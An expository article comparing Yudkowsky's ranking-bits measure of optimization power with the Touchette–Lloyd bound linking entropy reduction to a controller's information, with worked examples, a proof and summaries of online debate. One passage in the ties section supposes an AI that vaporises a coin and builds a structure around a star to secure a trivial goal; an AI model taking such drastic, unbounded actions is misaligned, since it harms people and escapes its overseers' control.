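# Outcome-ranking bits of optimization and mutual-information bounds on control

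## Background: states, actions, outcomes and bits

The bit is information theory's unit of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two proposals use bits to describe how strongly a process steers a system. Ranking bits, which their inventor called optimization power, measure how rarely an outcome at least as good would occur without steering. The Touchette–Lloyd bound is a theorem that limits how far a controller can narrow the spread of a system's possible states, given the controller's information about the system. Because both proposals use bits, the question arises whether they measure the same thing.

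A machine draws a string of five binary digits at random, with all 32 possible strings equally likely. A controller reads only the first two digits. It then sends the machine a five-digit binary string, and wherever that string has a 1, the machine flips the matching digit of the original. If the controller always sends the two digits it read followed by 000, the new string will begin with 00 whatever the draw. For example, if the machine draws 10110, the controller reads 10 and sends 10000, and the result is 00110.

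If strings with more zeros are preferred, ranking bits measure how good 00110 is by the share of strings that have at least as many zeros. The Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't require a preference among strings. It concerns how much the range of possible results has narrowed, and whether a controller that reads only two digits could have narrowed it further.

### Where the two proposals come from

Ranking bits come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had argued a day earlier that anyone who believes a mind is powerful, and knows something about its preferences, should expect it to steer the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. In the post he quantified this idea by asking how small a target an optimizing process had hit, and within how large a space of possibilities. He also used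 the number as evidence, since an outcome that would be very surprising without any optimizing process suggests that one was present.

The bound comes from physics and control engineering. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd observed that control theory recognises the importance of information but rarely treats it as the central quantity. They wanted to know how much a controller gains by measuring a system before acting on it. They likened such a controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that lowers a gas's entropy by using knowledge of its particles. They wrote that the ability to limit entropy is "a prerequisite to control", though controlling a system also takes more than that.

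Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), contains a new proof of the bound and applications to proportional controllers and chaotic maps. Physicists who study feedback still draw on both papers. For example, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) cites them alongside work on how bacteria navigate and on engines that run on measurements.

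### The common model

Both proposals fit the same framework. A system starts in an initial state X, a controller takes an action A, and a fixed rule, the dynamics, turns the state and action into an outcome Y. Because the rule may involve chance, it is written as a table of probabilities P(Y|X,A), which gives the probability of each outcome y for every state x and action a. In the string machine, X is the string the machine draws, A is the string the controller sends, and Y is the string after the flipping. Every entry in the machine's table is 0 or 1, because the state and action together determine the outcome.

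Touchette and Lloyd write C for the action and X′ for the outcome, and they merge the sensor that reads the system and the actuator that changes it into a single device. Yudkowsky's proposal includes only outcomes. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel restated it with actions, each with its own probability distribution over outcomes.

How the spread of states changes depends partly on the dynamics. For any one string the controller sends, the string machine turns different draws into different results, so 32 possibilities remain 32. Touchette and Lloyd use the single-digit version of this rule, a "controlled-NOT" gate, as their example. A machine with a reset button would instead turn every string into 00000 when the button was pressed, and the controller could press it without knowing the draw. A faulty machine that occasionally flipped a digit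 at random would send one state to several outcomes and so widen the spread.

Randomness in the dynamics adds no deep complication because, as Touchette and Lloyd point out, one can always replace a random rule with a set of deterministic rules and a hidden noise source that picks among them independently of the state and the action. Their variables take finitely many values. For continuous systems, they recommend dividing the range into small cells, because the entropy of a continuous variable can fall to minus infinity.

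A policy, P(A|X), specifies how the action depends on the initial state. Under a blind policy, the action does not depend on the state, so P(a|x) = P(a) for every x. Engineers call this open-loop control, and Touchette and Lloyd give the throttle and the hand brake as examples. A blind policy may be random, and it may exploit the statistics of the system. If the machine drew zeros more often than ones, a blind controller could take that into account, as long as its action did not depend on which string was drawn.

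A sighted policy does vary with the state, which is what engineers mean by closed-loop or feedback control. The controller that sends back the first two digits has a sighted policy. For either kind, the probability of a whole episode is a product:

P(x, a, y) = P(x) · P(a|x) · P(y|x,a)

Adding this up over all states and actions yields the probabilities of the outcomes. Under a blind policy the middle factor is simply P(a).

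For every sighted policy there is a matching blurred policy, the blind policy that uses each action equally often but without regard to the state. Its probabilities are the averages

P(a) = Σₓ P(x) · P(a|x)

In the string machine, the sighted controller sends 00000, 01000, 10000 and 11000 each a quarter of the time. The blurred policy picks one of these four at random, regardless of the original string, so all 32 strings remain equally likely in the result. The two policies take the same actions at the same rates, so any difference in their results comes from matching the action to the state.

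### Preferences and defaults

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. For example, ranking the 32 five-bit strings by their number of zeros gives six levels, from no zeros to five. The string 00110, with three zeros, ties with nine others and ranks below six, so 16 strings, including itself, are at least as good. The ordering doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, such as whether the step from three zeros to four matters more than the step from four to five. That requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number.

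The default distribution is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, used as a baseline for judging the one that occurred. A baseline is needed because good outcomes sometimes occur without any help. When there are finitely many outcomes, Yudkowsky allows simply counting them, which amounts to giving each the same probability, though he also describes the baseline as the probabilities that would hold in the absence of optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel interpret the default distribution as a person's beliefs about the outcome if that person does nothing or takes some default action.

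In the string machine these readings agree. A controller that sends 00000 flips nothing, and the 32 strings stay equally likely. But suppose each digit is independently zero with probability 3/4. Then the machine produces the string 00000 without intervention with probability (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, while its probability is 1/32, or about 3%, if we count all strings equally. A controller that ends up with 00000 therefore looks much more impressive compared with the equal count than with what would have happened anyway, so the default needs to be stated along with the ordering.

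### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, as everywhere in what follows, the formula is

H(X) = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x)

and states of probability zero contribute nothing. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability 1/2, each of which contributes half a bit, so its entropy is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four is easier to predict and has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. The machine's draw has 32 equally likely values, and H(X) = log 32 = 5 bits. One can read the figure as the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify the state; for some distributions, such as that of the biased coin, it is the average that efficient coding of long runs approaches.

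After the sighted controller has acted, the outcome begins with 00 and its last three digits remain random. Eight strings are equally likely, and H(Y) = 3 bits. The entropy reduction, written ΔH, is the difference:

ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits

A positive ΔH here means that the spread has shrunk, but Touchette and Lloyd (2000) use ΔH for an increase in one passage and for a decrease in another. Entropy doesn't depend on which states are left or whether anyone prefers them. If the controller had forced the first two digits to 11, H(Y) would still be 3 bits.

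Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the initial state and the action,

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the entropy of the state that remains, on average, for an observer who knows the action. Suppose that an observer learns only that the controller sent 10000. The draw must then have begun with 10, which leaves eight possible strings, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The same holds for the other three actions. An action that copies two of the five digits therefore has I(X;A) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits.

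Touchette and Lloyd write the same quantity as a sum of logarithms of ratios:

I(X;A) = Σₓ,ₐ P(x,a) log [ P(x,a) / (P(x) P(a)) ]

In the example, each of the 32 draws occurs with exactly one action, so each pair has probability 1/32. If state and action were independent, each of these pairs would have probability 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/128. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and averaging over the pairs gives 2 bits again.

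Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. A policy is therefore blind exactly when the mutual information between state and action is zero. Unlike the division into blind and sighted, mutual information comes in degrees, and it need not be a whole number. A controller that copies a single random digit through a sensor that errs a quarter of the time has only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. I(X;A) also counts only the dependence that shows up in the action, so a controller that reads all five digits but lets only two of them affect what it sends has I(X;A) = 2 bits.

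Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

D(P||Q) = Σᵧ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

Let P be the distribution of the outcome under the sighted controller and Q the uniform distribution over all 32 strings. Each of the eight strings that can occur has probability 1/8 under P and 1/32 under Q, so the ratio P/Q is 4 for each of them and D(P||Q) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

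The order of the arguments matters. D(Q||P) is infinite in this case because some strings have positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. The two directions can also differ when both are finite. The divergence of the coin that lands heads three times in four from a fair coin is about 0.19 bits, and the divergence in the other direction is about 0.21 bits.

Relative entropy ties the other two measures together. For a variable with N possible values, entropy equals log N minus the relative entropy from the uniform distribution, which for the controlled string gives 5 − 2 = 3 bits, as before. Mutual information is the relative entropy of the joint distribution P(x,a) from the product P(x)P(a). It is also the average, over initial states, of how far a sighted policy departs from its own blurred version:

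I(X;A) = Σₓ P(x) · D( P(A|x) || P(A) )

For every draw in the string machine, the sighted policy gives one action probability 1, and the blurred policy gives that action probability 1/4. The departure is always log 4, or 2 bits.

### A score and an inequality

The ranking-bits score of an outcome, given a preference ordering and a default distribution, is minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good. The string 00110 scores 1 bit if strings with more zeros are preferred, because half of all strings do as well or better. The score can be computed from a single run and does not depend on the initial state or the action, so it would be the same if the machine had drawn 00110 and the controller had left it alone.

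Nothing in the Touchette–Lloyd result is a score of this sort. The result is an inequality between two other quantities, the entropy reduction and the mutual information:

ΔH ≤ (blind maximum) + I(X;A)

The blind maximum is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution under the same dynamics. Both ΔH and I(X;A) describe a policy across all the draws the machine might make, so a single run does not determine either.

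The inequality sets an upper limit that a controller may not reach. Suppose the controller in the string machine still reads the first two digits but sends them in the last two places, so that it sends 00010 when the draw begins with 10. Its action still carries 2 bits of mutual information with the draw. But every draw leads to a different result, so all 32 strings remain equally likely and the entropy reduction is zero.

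## Outcome-ranking bits: definition, properties and objections

Yudkowsky's definition combines a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best, with a measure, such as a simple count, that assigns a size to any set of outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* takes the total measure of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved and divides it by the measure of the whole outcome space. The number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction.

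Suppose there are eight outcomes with no ties, and a process achieves the second best. Two outcomes are at least as good, the fraction is 2/8, and −log(1/4) = 2 bits. The full set of scores for eight outcomes is:

| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Ranking bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 5/8 | 0.68 |
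| Sixth | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Each additional bit halves the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because these fractions are extremely small in cases of interest. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. On the logarithmic scale, a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

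### The default distribution and the expected score

Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses the default distribution as the measure, and recommends it for finite cases too. If Q is the default distribution and y′ ≽ y means that y′ is at least as good as y, the score of an outcome is

R(y) = −log Σ Q(y′), summed over all y′ ≽ y

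A score of 2 bits now means that the default probability of doing this well was 1/4.

An action may lead to any of several outcomes, and a single score then depends partly on luck. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the score of an action as the average over the outcomes it may produce:

R(a) = Σᵧ P(y|a) · R(y)

The same average gives a score for a whole policy. The controller that forces the string machine's first two digits to 0 ends with two, three, four or five zeros, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. If more zeros are preferred and the default is uniform, these outcomes score 0.30, 1, 2.42 and 5 bits, so the policy's expected score is about 1.94 bits.

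### Ties, measures and irrelevant outcomes

Ties can only lower a score. If the best two of eight outcomes tie, each has two outcomes at least as good as itself, counting itself, so both score 2 bits. If one is even slightly better than the other, it scores 3 bits. If all eight tie, every outcome scores zero.

An ordering with few levels also keeps the maximum score low. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. Even if the AI vaporised the coin and built a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin was gone, it would score no more than about 1 bit.

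The choice of measure can matter as much as the ordering. For the string machine that favours zeros, 00000 scores 5 bits if we count all strings equally, but only 2.1 bits if we use the machine's own probabilities. For continuous outcomes, there may be no obvious way to count equally. Suppose someone wants a large square and gets one with a side of 5 metres, when the side could have been anything up to 10. Half of the possible sides are at least that long, so the square scores 1 bit. But if we spread the measure evenly over areas from 0 to 100 square metres, three quarters of them are at least 25, and the same square scores 0.42 bits. A default distribution removes this ambiguity because it gives "at least this large" the same probability however we describe the squares, but somebody still has to supply that distribution.

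Outcomes that nobody would seriously consider can also change the score. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one critic pointed out that search spaces are often unbounded and that enlarging them often doesn't make the problem harder. His example was compressing the human genome, where it probably makes no difference whether one searches all programs smaller than 1 gigabyte or all those smaller than 10. But if shorter programs rank higher, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score of a good short program, because the additional programs all rank below it. With a default distribution, an added outcome counts only in proportion to its default probability, so an impossible outcome changes nothing.

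### What a random draw scores

It would be natural to expect a process that does no steering to score zero. But zero is the score of the worst outcome, and a random draw usually does better than that. For eight equally likely outcomes with no ties, the average of the scores in the table is about 1.09 bits. For N such outcomes it is

log N − (1/N) · log(N!)

which gives 0.5 bits for two outcomes and 1.32 for 32. Ties bring the average down. In the string machine, where the 32 strings fall into only six levels, an uncontrolled draw averages 0.95 bits.

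As N grows, a random draw's average score approaches log₂(e), or about 1.44 bits. If the outcomes form a continuum without ties, the share of outcomes at least as good as a random draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The draw scores more than b bits exactly when that share is below 2⁻ᵇ, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵇ. Because this probability halves with each additional bit, the mean score is 1/ln 2, which equals log₂(e). With ties or finitely many outcomes, the probability of scoring at least b bits is never more than 2⁻ᵇ, so the average never exceeds log₂(e).

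An expected score of 1.4 bits is therefore not evidence of steering when there are many outcomes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested treating a distribution's average score against itself as a counterpart of entropy. One could then subtract it from the expected score, just as one subtracts entropy from cross-entropy to get relative entropy. For continuous outcomes without ties, this correction is always 1.44 bits. The default then scores zero and, unlike relative entropy, the corrected score can be negative for an action that does worse than chance.

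The problem grows when we add up scores. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post considered a machine that solves a puzzle with eight possible states and always leaves it in the best one. It scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two, because the chance of getting both results at random is 1/8 × 1/8. Adding scores is convenient for independent parts of one large task, but it also makes a machine look more powerful just because it ran more often. A process that draws at random from eight strictly ranked outcomes would score about 109 bits in a hundred runs.

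The commenter's remedy was to measure power by the expected score of a run, and to treat the score of any one run as the pressure exerted in that run. If a solver reaches the second-best state with probability p and the best otherwise, its expected score is 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p bits. Even if p is close to zero, an unlucky sample of three runs might give 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 7/3.

Additivity also depends on how we rank combinations of outcomes. Suppose two independent systems each have eight ranked outcomes, and a process achieves the second best in both. It scores 2 bits in each system, for a sum of 4 bits. The pair of outcomes also scores 4 bits if we count another pair as at least as good only when it is at least as good in both systems, because 4 of the 64 pairs then qualify. But this rule leaves some pairs unranked relative to each other. If we instead give each outcome from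 1 point for the worst to 8 for the best and rank pairs by their total, a best result combined with a third-best one ties with two second-best results. Six pairs are then at least as good, and the score falls to 3.4 bits.

### Higher expected utility with fewer bits

Ranking bits ignore the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so the expected score can be higher for the worse action when results are uncertain. For example, three outcomes might have utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with default probability 1/3. One action produces the middle outcome for certain, while another gives an even chance of the worst or the best.

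| Action | Expected utility | Expected ranking bits |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | log(3/2) = 0.58 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | ½ · 0 + ½ · log 3 = 0.79 |

The gamble has less expected utility but more ranking bits, because averaging the scores treats them as utilities, here 0, 0.58 and 1.58. The step from the middle score to the best is larger than the step from the worst to the middle, whereas the person's actual utilities put most of the gain in the lower step. With equally likely, strictly ranked outcomes, the top step is always one bit and the bottom step is always the smallest, so the expected score tends to favor gambling on the best result.

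Even without a utility function, averaging bits ranks lotteries that the ordering of outcomes alone doesn't rank. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described five states, A to E, in rising order, and a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The commenter argued that one can decide only by putting a number on how much better E is than D. With a uniform default, the lotteries have expected scores of 1.02 and 1.39 bits, so maximising expected bits would mean choosing the second, though a person with this ordering could reasonably prefer either.

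Yudkowsky had considered this situation. He wrote that if one knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, one can calculate how improbably high a plan's expected utility is relative to a measure over all possible plans. In the three-outcome case, the certain middle outcome would then rank above the gamble. This corrects the ranking, but it requires a measure over plans as well as a utility function.

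MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include utilities in an outcome's score. They felt that the second best of three outcomes should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Their variant measures utility relative to the worst outcome. It replaces the default probability of doing at least this well with the fraction of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits.

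MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the variant because it depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add an impossible outcome with utility −1000. The three real outcomes are now 1000, 1003 and 1004 above the worst, so the best contributes almost exactly a third of the total and its score rises to 1.58 bits. The score moves towards the ordinary ranking bits because the differences between the real outcomes are small compared with the large amount they share. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low, which is the wrong direction, but their objection still holds because an outcome with no chance of occurring shouldn't affect the result. When they later listed what a utility-based measure ought to satisfy, they ended up with little more than expected utility itself.

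A solution can also rank many bits higher than another while being only slightly more valuable. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong remarked that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A participant in the discussion replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the possible value, one bit is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits can add at most the remaining 1%.

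### Result and effort

Much of the criticism of ranking bits is that they don't measure how hard something was to do. A commenter named Toby illustrated this to Yudkowsky with two tasks, each requiring an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, even though composing a song takes much more work than writing the few lines of code that solve the first task.

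Yudkowsky answered that the string task looks easy because a person immediately sees the short program that solves it. A searcher that tried random strings and learned only whether each one passed would find the string task harder than the song. He concluded that what people call impressive is a complicated notion that depends on how humans search, and that one should build it from the simpler notion of ranking bits. A commenter on his follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), objected that a tester could also report how close each attempt came, which would again make the string task much easier than the song.

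Both are right about their own kind of searcher. A searcher that draws at random from the default needs 2ᵇ attempts on average to get a result of b bits, so ranking bits measure how difficult the result is for it. They need not measure difficulty for any other searcher. The discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* gives another example, which compares two problems. The first is to find a number that gives a required sum when added to a given number, which takes one subtraction. The second is to find values for the variables of a logical formula that make it true, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. One can arrange the two so that a random guess has the same chance of success. Solving either then earns the same score, although a machine that could quickly solve every problem of the second kind would be far more powerful than one that could only do arithmetic.

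A critic in the same discussion also objected that exhaustive search would get the maximum score. The reply was that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. If someone will destroy the machine in a year and the search needs longer than that, the machine achieves nothing and scores zero. This makes the score well defined for a system but leaves it undefined for an algorithm by itself.

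Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and he never meant the score to measure it. To measure intelligence, he proposed dividing the bits by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. He called the division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He still wanted resources to count somehow, because otherwise natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years and perhaps 10⁴⁴ trials, would look as intelligent as human engineers.

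Dividing by time works no better. When the forum LessWrong reran the original post in 2012, as *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader suggested measuring bits per second. The same reader noted that this figure would rise in proportion to clock speed, though running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

These objections rule out ranking bits as a measure of difficulty or skill. A person who happens to know the password to a huge abandoned bank account can achieve a great deal without being clever. But the score is still valid as a description of the result, and it doesn't require any knowledge of how the process works.

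### Ranking bits as evidence

Yudkowsky wrote that the score, when used as evidence for an optimizer, "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". A commenter replied that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bayesian updating instead requires the probability of the actual result under both hypotheses, with an optimizer and without one.

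The commenter's example was an optimizer that, if it exists, is certain to achieve at least 100 bits. Suppose we observe a 10-bit result. Without an optimizer, a result at least this good has probability only 1/1024. But with the optimizer, a 10-bit result is impossible, so the observation rules the optimizer out.

How strongly a given score indicates an optimizer therefore depends on what results one expects from an optimizer. Suppose instead that an optimizer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 200 bits. The probability of a result between 10 and 11 bits is then 1/200 with the optimizer. Without it, for continuous outcomes, the probability is 1/1024 − 1/2048 = 1/2048. The evidence favours the optimizer by about 10 to 1, not 1024 to 1. Under this assumption each further bit doubles the odds, up to 200 bits, and the commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's reasoning works if every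 number of bits is equally probable given an optimizer. The definition doesn't include this assumption, so it has to be stated separately.

The ordering needs evidence too. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits under an ordering that puts that sequence alone at the top. Yudkowsky's safeguard was to posit a mind with certain preferences and a certain power only if doing so shortens the total description of what one observes, including the statement of the preferences. For an arbitrary sequence, stating the preference takes about as many bits as it saves. He added that even a short description may not be enough. If a coin always lands heads, one can say so without attributing a wish to the coin. An optimizer is a useful hypothesis when we can predict where a process will end up but not the steps it will take.

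This accounting partly answers the objection about p-values, because he counted an optimizer's power among the things one has to infer from the evidence. But the score alone still doesn't measure how strong the evidence is.

### Dependence on the observer

If the default distribution represents somebody's beliefs, the score may seem to describe the observer more than the process. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader found it strange that learning how an agent works would make its results less optimized, or that a program would stop being an optimizer for a programmer who knows where it will end up. Another replied that the score measures how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, and that one can reason from this assumption while knowing it is false.

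The critic still objected, comparing the proposal to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis of an atom predicts the world. The defender then separated the definition of optimization from its measure. In the defender's view, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering, and ranking bits measure how much occurs, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. A third participant thought that length is a property of the world in a way that probabilities aren't.

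The defender's reply makes the score independent of what we know about the agent, because Q is fixed on the assumption that the agent is absent. The score still depends on what we know about everything else. The third participant observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default must differ between the two places, and whoever assigns it must already know a good deal about what makes things easy or hard.

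*Vingean Agency* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, treats some dependence on the observer as a real feature of agency. Demski considers an observer, Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob can't predict her actions, so he can narrow down what will happen only by working out what would serve her goals. If Bob comes to understand more than Alice, he can predict her directly, and from his point of view her agency in this sense disappears. Demski suggests that ranking bits are arguably one way to formalise this kind of agency. Ants looking for food in a kitchen have little of it for someone who knows how they search, though even that person may find it easier to assume that the ants will find the food.

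A commenter saw no problem here and argued that someone who can compute the details doesn't need abstractions. For example, they could use a helium balloon's molecules to predict its rise without the idea of density. Demski replied that one can't connect temperature to the motion of atoms without some notion of uncertainty. He thought that accounts of agency that assume an observer who can predict everything might likewise be missing something.

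### Removing the agent from the baseline

Demski has also raised a more practical difficulty, which is that constructing the default distribution requires forgetting the very agent one wants to measure. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive, because the friend knows the way. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction. To get this baseline from their actual beliefs, the visitor must delete the friend's competence and keep everything else, including the streets, the car and the location of the airport. Demski suspects that a general procedure for this would need some way of detecting agents. If so, we can use ranking bits to confirm that something is an agent once we have picked it out, but not to find it.

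The difficulty is smaller when the agent's boundary is given in advance. In the string machine, the controller's only influence is the string it sends, so what to remove is clear.

It can still be unclear what should replace the controller. In the machine that favours zeros, a replacement that always sends 00000 makes the machine's own draw the default, and the result 00000 scores 2.1 bits, as before. A replacement that sends a random string makes every digit a fair coin flip, and the same result scores 5 bits. Both replacements are blind policies, and the preference ordering gives no reason to choose one over the other.

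## The Touchette–Lloyd bound on entropy reduction

The Touchette–Lloyd bound also measures a controller against a blind one, but it always uses the most effective blind controller for the dynamics. For any dynamics P(Y|X,A), any initial distribution and any policy,

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

where B is the blind maximum:

B = max [ H(X) − H(Y) ], over all initial distributions P(x) and all fixed actions a

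The definition considers only controllers that take the same action every time, but a blind policy can also pick actions at random. Picking at random can't reduce entropy further, because it mixes the outcomes of several actions, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. Touchette and Lloyd stated this as a separate theorem in 2000. For example, if a coin lands heads three times in four, a controller that always or never turns it over leaves its entropy at 0.81 bits, while one that turns it over half the time raises it to 1 bit.

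### The proof

The proof that Touchette and Lloyd gave in 2004 treats a sighted controller as a collection of blind ones, one for each action. Suppose the controller has taken action a. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the initial state, given this action, is

P(x|a) = P(a|x) · P(x) / P(a)

and the distribution of the outcome is

P(y|a) = Σₓ P(y|x,a) · P(x|a)

When a sighted policy takes action a, it produces the same distribution of outcomes as a blind policy that always takes a in a system that starts from P(x|a). In the string machine, the sighted controller sends 10000 only when the draw begins with 10. Its results in those cases match those of a blind controller that always sends 10000 to a machine whose draws all begin with 10.

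The blind maximum covers every initial distribution, including P(x|a). Therefore

H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ B

This holds for each action the controller uses, so it also holds on average:

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Adding H(X) to both sides and moving H(X|A) to the right gives

H(X) − H(Y|A) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|A) = B + I(X;A)

The left side contains H(Y|A), the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, whereas the entropy reduction contains H(Y). Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty about the outcome on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) therefore can't increase the left side, and the theorem follows.

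Touchette and Lloyd stated the result for H(Y) because they wanted control to mean a reduction in uncertainty for all observers, whether or not they know what the controller did. A measuring device that does not affect the system reduces uncertainty only for those who read it.

### How a controller falls short of the limit

The last step of the proof drops the difference H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the mutual information between the outcome and the action. Keeping it gives a stronger inequality:

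ΔH + I(Y;A) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The controller that reads the first two digits but sends them in the last two places leaves the first two unchanged. Anyone who knows its action therefore knows two digits of the outcome, so I(Y;A) = 2 bits. The blind maximum is zero, because each fixed action only rearranges the strings. The inequality becomes 0 + 2 ≤ 0 + 2. The entropy does not fall, because all the information that could have reduced it remains as a correlation between action and outcome.

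Sometimes a small change in the policy removes the correlation. Suppose a controller tries to bring a normally distributed quantity to zero, using a sensor whose normally distributed error has the same variance as the quantity. The reading carries half a bit of information about the quantity. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, only the sensor's error remains, which is as spread out as the original quantity, so ΔH = 0. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance halves and ΔH is half a bit, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd showed that, for a quantity of variance P and an error of variance N, the controller reaches the limit by multiplying the reading by P/(P + N) before subtracting it. What remains is then independent of the reading.

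A controller can also lose ground in the first step of the proof, when an action reduces entropy by less than B on the states to which the controller applies it. The two losses together account for the whole gap between the limit and the result:

B + I(X;A) − ΔH = I(Y;A) + Σₐ P(a) · [ B − H(X|a) + H(Y|a) ]

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a controller reaches the limit exactly when its outcome is independent of its action and every action it uses achieves the blind maximum on the states that trigger it. The string machine's good controller meets both conditions, because the last three digits stay random whatever the controller sends and no action could do better than zero.

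### Why the blind maximum covers every initial distribution

The inequality is false if a sighted policy is compared with the best blind policy acting on the same initial distribution, although that comparison would seem more natural. *Proof Explained*, a LessWrong post that walks through the theorem and introduced the terms "blind" and "sighted" for the two kinds of policy, gives a counterexample. The state and the action are both strings of five binary digits. The outcome is 00000 if they are equal and a random draw from the other 31 strings if they differ.

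Suppose that the initial state is equally likely to be 10101 or 11111. A controller that reads the state and copies it always gets 00000, so it reduces entropy from 1 bit to zero using 1 bit of information. A blind controller can match the state at most half the time. When it misses, the outcome may be any of 31 strings, and the final entropy is

H(Y) = 1 + ½ · log 31 = 3.48 bits

The best blind policy from this starting point therefore has ΔH = 1 − 3.48 = −2.48 bits. If the natural version of the inequality were true, the sighted controller could reduce entropy by at most −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but it reduces entropy by 1 bit.

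The proof explains the failure. Once the sighted controller has chosen its action, the conditional distribution P(x|a) contains only one state. A blind policy that starts from that known state can match the sighted controller every time and keep the entropy at zero. The blind term therefore has to allow for this easier starting point, even though no blind policy could do as well from the original one.

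For these dynamics, the blind maximum is exactly 0 bits. Under a fixed action, the state and the outcome have the same probability of being a match or a miss. Given a miss, the outcome is uniform over 31 strings, while the state is spread over at most 31. A fixed action therefore never reduces entropy, and it leaves entropy unchanged when the state is known. For the controller that copies the state, the correct inequality is 1 ≤ 0 + 1, so this controller reaches the bound.

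Touchette's master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), works through a similar apparent counterexample. A particle is equally likely to be in any of N positions in a box, and a controller learns which half contains it. The controller can then compress that half, forcing the particle to the end of the box. Compressing the wrong half leaves the particle equally likely to be anywhere.

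With eight positions, the sighted controller uses 1 bit of information to reduce entropy from 3 bits to 1, leaving two possible outcomes, one at each end. A blind controller facing the same eight positions reduces entropy by only 0.78 bits. Using that figure as the blind term would give a limit of 1.78 bits, less than the sighted controller's 2-bit reduction. But once we know which half contains the particle, the correct compression reduces entropy by 2 bits. With that figure as the blind term, the limit is 3 bits and the sighted controller stays within it.

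The 2000 paper by Touchette and Lloyd defines the blind term only as the maximum entropy decrease that open-loop control can obtain, without specifying the initial distributions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) repeats the result in similar words. A reader could easily take either version to mean that both policies start from the same distribution. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper explicitly takes the maximum over all initial distributions and notes that considering the original distribution alone isn't enough.

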